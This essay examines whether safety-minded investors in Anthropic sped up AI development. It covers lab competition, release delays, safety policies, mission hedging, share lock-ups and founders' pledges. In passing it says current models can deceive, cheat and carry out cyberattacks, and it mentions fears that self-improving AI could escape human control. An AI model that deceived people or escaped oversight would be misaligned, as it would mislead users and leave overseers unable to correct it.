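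Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, examine how investors compete to own companies that do good. They find that some alternatives to the most common social investing strategies achieve more and can also earn higher returns. They also find that a company can sometimes do more good by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. Safety-minded investors who compete with each other for Anthropic shares today face the problem Green and Roth study, since the company would be well funded without them.

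Tallinn may have made a difference to Anthropic's funding even though he made large profits. Oehmke and Opp's responsible fund has to accept lower returns to change anything, but their model assumes that other investors judge companies correctly and have plenty of money to spend. If 21 of 22 venture capitalists misjudged Anthropic, an early backer could supply money that nobody else would have offered and still make a large profit. Had those firms been eager to invest, they would probably have bid up the price, and the early backers would have made less.

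## Does safety-minded money speed up AI development?

Alameda probably gave Anthropic between $200 million and $500 million that it would not otherwise have had. Such funding speeds up AI development if the lab uses it to build more capable frontier models, or if the lab's existence makes rivals move faster. It could also slow development if a careful leading lab persuades others to be careful too. Critics and defenders of Anthropic mostly disagree about which of these effects is larger.

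### From capital to faster progress

The most direct route is through computing power and staff, since a lab with more money can train a larger model sooner. Suppose the leading lab's budget grows by a factor *g* every year, and an investor increases it by a fraction *x*. The lab then reaches any given level of spending earlier by

time gained = ln(1 + *x*) ÷ ln(*g*) years

If a lab's budget triples every year, an extra 10% gains it about a month, and doubling the budget gains it about seven and a half months. These estimates probably overstate the effect, because some research takes time however much a lab spends. They also apply only to a leading lab, because helping another lab catch up does not by itself bring any new capability into the world sooner.

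Anthropic was still catching up in 2021. By the summer of 2022, according to Perrigo's TIME profile *Inside Anthropic*, it had trained a chatbot far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen before. The early investors' money may therefore have been funding frontier development within about a year.

A new competitor can also make rivals release products sooner, even if its own models are no better. The best evidence is Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's 2023 report in The Atlantic on the launch of ChatGPT. They wrote that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, and that in November OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch one within weeks. Anthropic faces the same pressure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cites three sources who said in September, just after Amodei had called for the whole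 industry to slow down, that the company was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

The last way safety-minded money could speed up AI development is by improving a lab's reputation, which helps it recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew of some responsible practice there. Recruits who would otherwise have stayed at a university or a safety nonprofit add to the industry's total effort, while those who chose Anthropic over OpenAI change who builds the models more than how fast the industry moves. Nobody seems to have counted how many of each Anthropic hired.

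Safety credentials can attract investors too. Anthropic's first two rounds brought in only about half a percent of what it had raised by October 2026. If that early money made the later rounds possible, it mattered far more than its share of the total.

### Labs founded in reaction to other labs

People who distrusted an existing lab helped start OpenAI and, later, Anthropic. For OpenAI, the evidence includes emails released through Musk's lawsuit. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In early 2016, Musk told his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress.

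These emails are better evidence than Musk's testimony a decade later, because nobody wrote them to win a lawsuit. They show that fear of DeepMind was a motive, but not that OpenAI would never have existed without it. Musk's investment in DeepMind may also have unintentionally sped up AI. It gave him a close view of the company, and what he saw alarmed him enough to fund a competitor.

Anthropic's founders have described their reasons less consistently. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group believed both that models would keep improving with more computing power and that developers also needed to work on alignment, because more computing power would not give a model good values. A syndicated ArcaMax report from February 2026 instead cites his worries about OpenAI's speed and commercialization, an explanation compatible with the first.

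Anthropic's founders expected so much from larger models that they were likely to build them wherever they worked. If no one had funded Anthropic, some of them might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its work. When they left, OpenAI lost its vice president of research and several researchers who had worked on GPT-3. Any estimate of how much Anthropic sped up AI development should subtract the progress OpenAI lost as a result, but nobody can measure that loss.

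### The critics' case

The 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong that prompted Tallinn's debate with his critics calls Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". Much of its evidence comes from their time at OpenAI, and it draws heavily on Karen Hao's book about that company. Amodei co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. For GPT-3, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips of a supercomputer that Microsoft was about to deliver, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, which would give it a lead it could use for safety work.

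According to the essay, this helped start the race it was supposed to win. Bill Gates was the only holdout among the Microsoft leaders considering an investment in OpenAI until a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 won him over in April 2019. Microsoft invested three months later. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders published a paper showing how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and size, which also showed competitors where to invest. After GPT-3 came out, DeepMind gave more resources to language models. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had already circulated a memo at DeepMind arguing for larger models.

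The essay also blames a safety technique that Paul Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. It was meant to help AI follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Even if Open Philanthropy had restricted its grant that year to alignment research, the money could still have sped up product development.

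The essay's guess is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting partly supports this. Google's executives refused to pool the company's computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies invested heavily only after its release. But Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it mostly kept internal. It is hard to say how long Google would have waited without pressure from a rival.

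The author admits the essay is not a balanced analysis. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of its factual claims were wrong, and that they would have quit years ago if they had agreed with it. The sections on GPT-2 and GPT-3 are more relevant to OpenAI's donors than to Anthropic's investors, who bought their shares after most of the events those sections describe.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes a more recent case. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, summarises the organisers' three main charges:

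- Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.
- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety measures.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Irving, Nate Soares, and Oliver Hart, the economist who co-wrote the model of selling and voting discussed earlier. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the institute that Tallinn co-founded, also signed. Another signer, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, so he probably doesn't object to Anthropic speeding it up. The signatures show that many different people distrust Anthropic, but they are not evidence about the pace of AI.

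The prospectus is stronger evidence because Anthropic wrote it for investors and can be sued over false statements. In it, the company says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also expects its success to depend largely on having the best frontier models, and warns that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

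Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses "closing the loop" for a possible future stage in which AI agents build and train models themselves. By that June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Fortune (2026), and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. That doesn't mean progress was eight times as fast, but a company that uses each model to build the next one faster is trying to speed up at least its own research.

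Some former employees think the original strategy drifted. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, says that Anthropic first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing the frontier as desirable. Zarkesh joined in late 2024, so the account of the early years is second-hand. Zarkesh thinks the change happened because people who believe their lab is the most responsible have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

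### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Amodei argues that many companies and governments can build powerful AI, so the others would carry on if Anthropic stopped, and he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first. One defender on LessWrong went further, arguing that when people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and any delay is a smaller benefit.

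Amodei also argues that safety researchers need strong models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying that year's models to learn about today's risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he argues that researchers could now do far more with an extra year or two.

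If he is right, losing a year in 2021 did less harm than losing a year now would. But a lab that speeds up early progress still makes dangerous models arrive sooner, unless someone later slows development by at least as much. This part of the defence therefore depends on that later slowdown, which has barely begun.

His other main argument is the "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and competition makes rivals copy them. When recruits accept a job because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

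Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a lab in second place can also set an example, as Amodei admits in a footnote, and that Anthropic induces others to race by racing for the lead. Spreading Anthropic's practices does little to make up for this if, as Mowshowitz thinks, even the best of them are far from adequate. The tradeoff is much more attractive to someone who thinks good engineering can make AI safe.

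In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) criticises Anthropic but accepts that it has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices, and that its commercial success helps it influence policy. CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. This closely resembles DeepMind's old plan, which Tallinn thinks failed once rivals appeared. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for research.

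Even if Anthropic has not sped up AI development, it might still owe the public more than it has done. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he does not know whether expecting to be safer than the competition makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the situation that makes building it seem necessary.

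### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Judging Anthropic's overall effect requires comparing how much it sped up AI development with how much risk it removed. If it brought dangerous models forward by six months, and each lost year adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, its safety research and example would have to reduce that chance by more than one percentage point to lower the risk overall. No one can estimate these numbers well, but release dates, rivals' policies and budgets give some indication of their size.

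The best-known release decision was Anthropic's choice not to launch Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports that Amodei worried about what would follow a launch, although it could have made the roughly 50-person company rich and famous. In a February 2026 podcast interview summarised by NDTV, Amodei said he had wanted to avoid an arms race in which companies released models without proper checks. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after competitors had taken the lead in the market.

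The delay is well supported. Tallinn described it in 2023, and the rumours at OpenAI are consistent with it. The evidence that safety was the motive is mainly Amodei's own account. Safety may have been the main reason, but Anthropic may also have had practical reasons, since it was short of money for training and a company of 50 people would have struggled to serve millions of users.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint can have postponed a public race by at most about five months. Waiting until March could not have prevented a race that had already started. And if OpenAI hurried because it had heard about Claude, keeping Claude private did not remove the pressure. One LessWrong commenter estimated a probability of about 30% that ChatGPT owed much to somebody seeing or hearing about a Claude demonstration. That is only a guess, but Anthropic may have made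 a sincere and expensive sacrifice that gained very little time.

Amodei has since pointed to a longer delay. While defending Anthropic in October 2026, he said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Such delays reduce the harm from early release, but they slow the race only if Anthropic also refrains from using the unreleased model to build the next one.

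### Safety policies that rivals adopted

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to test models for dangerous abilities and to hold back more capable ones until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The order of events suggests that rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy, but they also had other reasons to adopt one. The evaluation group now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic probably made such policies more common, or at least made them appear sooner. It is harder to know whether the policies changed what rivals did.

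By 2026, OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic in risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks it first because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. A defender could call this an example of the race to the top. A critic could answer that OpenAI evidently did not need Anthropic in the lead to improve.

Companies can also loosen their rules together. According to the same index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using its technology, so at least in this case, keeping some limits substantially hurt Anthropic.

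A clearer test of Amodei's theory has only just begun. He says outside evaluators have started working with Anthropic and have access similar to employees', and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the industry. If the other labs give evaluators equally close access over the next year, and the people involved credit Anthropic's example, the theory will have much better support than it has now.

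### Slowing down only together

Over 2026 Anthropic became much more willing to talk about slowing down, but usually on the condition that others do the same.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| February | Drops its unilateral commitments to pause | None |
| June | Calls for an industry-wide pause | Would pause if others near the frontier verifiably did |
| September | Amodei proposes limits on the pace of progress | Needs coordination within the industry, then between countries |
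| November | Postpones the main training run of its next model until at least January | None reported |

The condition has a reasonable basis, since a lab that pauses alone may only lose ground to less careful rivals. But a condition nobody can meet also leaves the lab free to carry on. The State of Brand, a business site, notes that systems for verifying a pause do not exist yet, and that Anthropic concedes they could take well over a decade to build. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. He instead wants legal speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of building its successors.

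Other major developers publicly backed his September proposal, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. But backing a proposal is easy, and within the same week Anthropic was considering how to respond to GPT-6 Astra.

The November decision is more substantial. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic postponed the training to deal with safety and security concerns. Anthropic did not wait for the rest of the industry, so the delay counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. But the delay is short so far, and outsiders cannot check when the training would otherwise have started.

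Anthropic's share price rose after it announced the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One day's trading proves little, but it does not fit the common assumption that shareholders punish a lab for being careful. OpenAI's response will be better evidence, since it could wait too or use the time to pull ahead. The case for a safety-focused lab depends on rivals sometimes following its example even when that puts them at a disadvantage.

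### How much of the money goes to safety

If safety-minded backers mainly paid for safety research, their money did less to speed up AI development directly than the total invested suggests. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but he gives no figure. A breakdown of the company's computing power between training new models, serving customers and safety research would help.

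Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret, because safety research can also speed up AI development. The 2017 method for learning from human preferences was safety research, and it became an essential part of commercial chatbots. Better monitoring may likewise speed up a lab's research by letting it give its AI agents more work with less supervision. The outside evaluators could help if Anthropic lets them see how it divides its computing power and publish what they find.

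## Investing in labs to fund safety work with the returns

Anthropic's early investors can choose to spend their profits on safety research, though they could not decide how much of their original investment went to it. In his 2025 debate with critics, Jaan Tallinn described his policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He defended it partly by saying that AI founders can raise money without him. He also said that he gives away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his giving more if AI advances faster.

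Together, those last two points make lab shares more attractive to him than an equally profitable investment in, say, property, because the shares should make him richest in the futures where money for safety matters most. Choosing investments this way for any charitable cause is called mission hedging.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Roth Tran, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asks how much a foundation should invest in companies whose activities it opposes. Some foundations refuse to own such shares, while others ignore the conflict and seek the best return. Roth Tran argues that both may be missing an opportunity. A foundation that fights lung cancer has more to do when people smoke more, which is also when tobacco companies earn more. Owning tobacco shares would therefore give it more money when it needs more.

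In her model, a foundation invests its endowment, and then an unexpected change affects both its returns and the amount of harm in the world. The foundation then spends everything it has on reducing that harm. It gains from holding shares in a company that causes the harm if each dollar does more good when there is more harm, provided the expected return is not too low. A dollar might do more good then because damage accelerates, as when a species is about to lose the last of its habitat, or because the foundation's programme removes a fixed fraction of the harm, as when an advertising campaign persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit.

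She told the American Economic Association (2019), which published the paper, that this was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not a general argument against divestment. The strategy suits a donor with one cause much better than a university with broad goals.

In *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’*, Hillebrandt (2018) applied the idea to AI. He suggested that donors worried about AI might buy shares in companies that could speed up its development, then give the profits to groups working to reduce its risks.

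### An example with two futures

Suppose a donor plans to invest $10 million for five years and then spend the proceeds on AI safety. Fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. If she buys an index fund, she will have $15 million either way. If she buys shares in an AI lab, she will have $24 million after fast progress but only $4 million after slow progress. The lab shares would be worth $14 million on average, so an investor who cared only about money would choose the index fund.

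Now suppose that $1 million of safety work does one unit of good after slow progress and three after fast progress.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by $1 million | 3 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Index fund | $15 million, 45 units | $15 million, 15 units | $15 million, 30 units |
| Lab shares | $24 million, 72 units | $4 million, 4 units | $14 million, 38 units |

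The lab shares do 27% more good with 7% less money. The reason is that

average good = average money × average value of money + covariance

where the covariance measures how strongly the money and its value rise together. It is zero for the index fund, which gives 15 × 2 = 30. For the lab shares it is 10, which gives 14 × 2 + 10 = 38.

If a dollar does *v* times as much good after fast progress as after slow progress, the lab shares win when

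24*v* + 4 > 15*v* + 15, or *v* > 1.22

Lab shares therefore do more good than the index fund only if a dollar does at least 22% more good after fast progress than after slow progress. If a dollar does the same good in both futures, the index fund does slightly better. If fast progress leaves too little time to use the money well, the index fund does much better. For example, if $1 million does one unit of good after fast progress and three after slow progress, the index fund does 30 units and the lab shares do 18.

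### Is safety money worth more when AI advances quickly?

The essay *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, which uses data up to 2022, compares safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, where any idea might solve the problem. If advanced AI is decades away, someone else will probably draw a crucial idea later, so paying for it now achieves little. If advanced AI is close, there may be no later chance to find that idea. This supports Tallinn's view that his money matters more when progress is fast.

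But the essay also gives a reason to do the opposite. If safety requires a certain amount of research before advanced AI arrives, very fast progress may leave too little time to complete it, and extra research would then achieve nothing. Donors who think this is likely should want more money in futures where progress is slow, because the research could still be finished in time. Which view is right depends on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knows.

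The essay's other objection is that AI shares may not track AI progress closely. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means two things move in perfect step and 0 means they are unrelated. Shares in chip makers tracked AI test scores barely better than the overall stock market did. The essay concludes that a donor would usually do better with a diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money.

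Those data come from a time when the leading publicly traded AI companies were giants like Google, which earned most of their money from other things. Anthropic's shares should be a better hedge because the company does little besides AI. But they fell from $111.50 at the start of trading to about $88 by the end of the next day, though AI had not slowed down. They could also fall while AI advanced quickly if another lab pulled ahead of Anthropic.

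Many other safety-minded people now own the same shares. If AI advances quickly and Anthropic does well, its founders, staff and early backers will all have far more to give away at once. Safety groups will then find it harder to use each extra dollar well, so *v* could fall below 1.22. A donor who starts buying Anthropic shares now therefore has a weaker case for mission hedging than Tallinn had in 2021.

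### Harm done by the investment

Hillebrandt warns that mission hedging backfires if the company would not otherwise have raised the money, as with seed funding for a new tobacco product. The danger is much smaller on the stock market. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors would have to account for at least 20% of the money invested in a polluting company for their selling to make it clean up. She advises foundations to keep their stakes small and explain that they are not endorsing the company.

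In the example, buying the lab shares does 8 units more good than buying the index fund, which is about what $4 million of safety work achieves on average. If investing the donor's $10 million does more harm than that by speeding up the lab, she should buy the index fund. Buying a few shares on the stock market in 2026 would do almost no harm of this kind. The harm done by investing in Anthropic's first funding rounds depends on whether other investors would have supplied the money instead, and Tallinn believes they would have.

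Those rounds produced by far the largest profits. Tallinn invested again in the Series B, and if he paid what Alameda paid, each dollar he put into that round was worth about $74 at the listing price. A defender can argue that $74 of safety work makes up for a lot of acceleration. But any acceleration has already happened, while the safety work depends on whether Tallinn can sell the shares and find good uses for the money in time.

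### Selling the shares in time

Tallinn agrees that this is a weakness. He wrote in 2025 that the difficulty of turning his shares into cash was a big constraint on his giving, and that his policy does not work too well if advanced AI arrives very soon. To do as much good as with the index fund, the donor in the example needs to sell at least 78% of her lab shares in time after fast progress.

The November 2026 listing made selling easier, but not immediately, because early shareholders and staff had agreed to lock-ups, which bar them from selling for a set period. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the release dates from the prospectus. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued.

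| Date | Shares released, up to | Running total, as part of 15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 2% |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 4% |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 6% |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 8% |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 10% |
| Shortly after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| In stages over the following months | The rest | 100% |

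Only staff, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers could sell on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that they could sell at most 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Outside investors like Tallinn probably cannot sell until mid-December at the earliest. According to AsiaOne, many employees cannot give away most of their shares until the spring.

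A donor with other wealth can partly avoid this problem by spending that wealth first and keeping the lab shares for later. Tallinn, for example, owns cryptocurrency, which is much easier to sell than lab shares. But safety groups also need time to hire people and do research, so even money that arrives in the spring of 2027 may not produce results until a year or two later. If the danger is as close as Tallinn now believes, much of the profit from his Anthropic shares may come too late to help.

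### What Tallinn and Moskovitz have given

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants to groups that work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's future. One of his critics counted about $16 million of SFF grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn did not dispute the figures, but said the page they came from leaves out about half of his giving. His total for 2024 may therefore have been closer to $80 million.

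This growth does not show that Tallinn's AI investments are paying for safety work. He named cryptocurrency prices and illiquidity as limits on what he could give. When asked whether he had taken any profits out of Anthropic yet, he replied only that illiquidity was a problem. He did get cash for his DeepMind shares in 2014, but they were worth perhaps $6 million, a small part of what he has given since.

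A spokesman for Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna told the New York Times that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the stock market, according to the article that Jacobine reposted. They can no longer keep the money, but the spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell who runs it, whether it has sold any shares, or whether it has to spend anything on AI safety.

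Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker they fund, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but AI safety is only one of its causes, alongside global health and animal welfare. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. The couple could reasonably spend their Anthropic profits on causes other than AI safety. That might do a great deal of good, but it would not make up for any risk their investment added.

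### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the listing price, about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since it started. Nothing public suggests that the pledge is legally binding, so any of them could delay or back out.

Little of this money has visibly reached charities so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that Dario Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds. That is just under 2% of his original holding, and the funds may hold the shares for years before making any grants. According to Zinner, existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of stock in the listing. The founders were among the sellers, but there is no public account of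 what they did with the cash.

The founders have not promised to spend all of the money on AI safety either. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one of them would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of danger around AI may push this group to give faster.

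Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Lichtenberg puts this at 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2% every time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If it does so after the first such rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its stake would be worth 2.1 times as much, ignoring dilution.

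This works somewhat like a mission hedge, since the fund grows fastest if AI does. But the fund's mission is much broader than safety. Anthropic gives workers harmed by AI as an example of whom the fund might help. The company plans to keep its own safety research in-house, because that research also has commercial value. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which prevents Anthropic from buying political influence this way but also means the fund cannot pay anyone to lobby for AI safety laws.

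Anthropic, which is a company and not a charity, owns the fund outright. When it asked shareholders for approval, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges commit about 20% of its shares to the public benefit. The fund and the founders' pledges account for about 13%, so the rest presumably comes mostly from employees' pledges and the shares Anthropic gives to match them.

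These gifts already appear in the company's accounts. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash charity expense to prospective investors. Ordinary shareholders bear part of the cost, because each new share given to charity dilutes their stakes.

### When critics depend on a lab's shares

Suppose a foundation owns $5 billion of Anthropic shares and funds a group that campaigns to stop labs from training larger models. If the campaign succeeds and the shares lose half their value, the foundation loses $2.5 billion and may have to cut the group's next grant. A mission hedger should in theory accept that loss, since safety work needs less money if AI develops more slowly. But the foundation has staff to pay and has probably made promises to other groups, so it has a reason to prefer funding milder critics.

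A smaller fall in the share price could also cause trouble. The stock the founders had pledged lost about $31 billion in value between the first trade and the end of the next day. A safety group that hires based on such pledges might have to lay people off a few months later.

Some evidence suggests that money from shareholders has not silenced critics. For example, the leaders of Tallinn's Future of Life Institute signed the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. But groups that soften their criticism to protect their funding rarely say so, and the pressure to do so will grow if Anthropic's founders and staff become the main donors to AI safety.

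SFF's one partial safeguard is that it combines its evaluators' estimates of how much good each extra dollar would do at each group that applies. This makes it harder for Tallinn to deny funding to a critic he dislikes, though the total he can give still depends on his wealth. Because of their transfer to the nonprofit, Moskovitz and Tuna do not profit personally if Anthropic's critics fail. The transfer would protect grantees better if the nonprofit published its name, holdings and grants.

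Funders could go further by selling their shares on a schedule fixed in advance, so they have no reason to time a grant around the share price. They could also promise several years of grants in dollars and keep enough cash to honour them. Both measures weaken the hedge, because a funder who has sold her shares no longer gets richer when AI speeds up. A weaker hedge is probably acceptable for grants to groups whose main job is to criticise labs, since their independence matters more than a somewhat larger budget. Funders who own no lab shares could also take over the grants to these groups.

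### The collapse of FTX's philanthropy

Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable giving shows what can happen when many safety groups rely on one fortune. His Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022, much of it to work on AI. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. Some groups lost money they had already budgeted, and others worried that FTX's bankruptcy estate would demand back what they had spent.

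Money from Anthropic shares is safer than FTX's money in one important way. Nobody has suggested that Tallinn, Moskovitz or the founders bought their shares with stolen money, so charities could keep the cash they had already received if the shares became worthless. But the founders' pledges, the company's fund and many employees' gifts all depend on Anthropic's share price, much as the Future Fund depended on FTX.

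Bankman-Fried's fortune was also a poor hedge against AI risk. It rose and fell with cryptocurrency, which has little to do with how fast AI advances, and it collapsed less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Alameda's Anthropic shares would have been a much better hedge, but the proceeds from their sale went to FTX's creditors.
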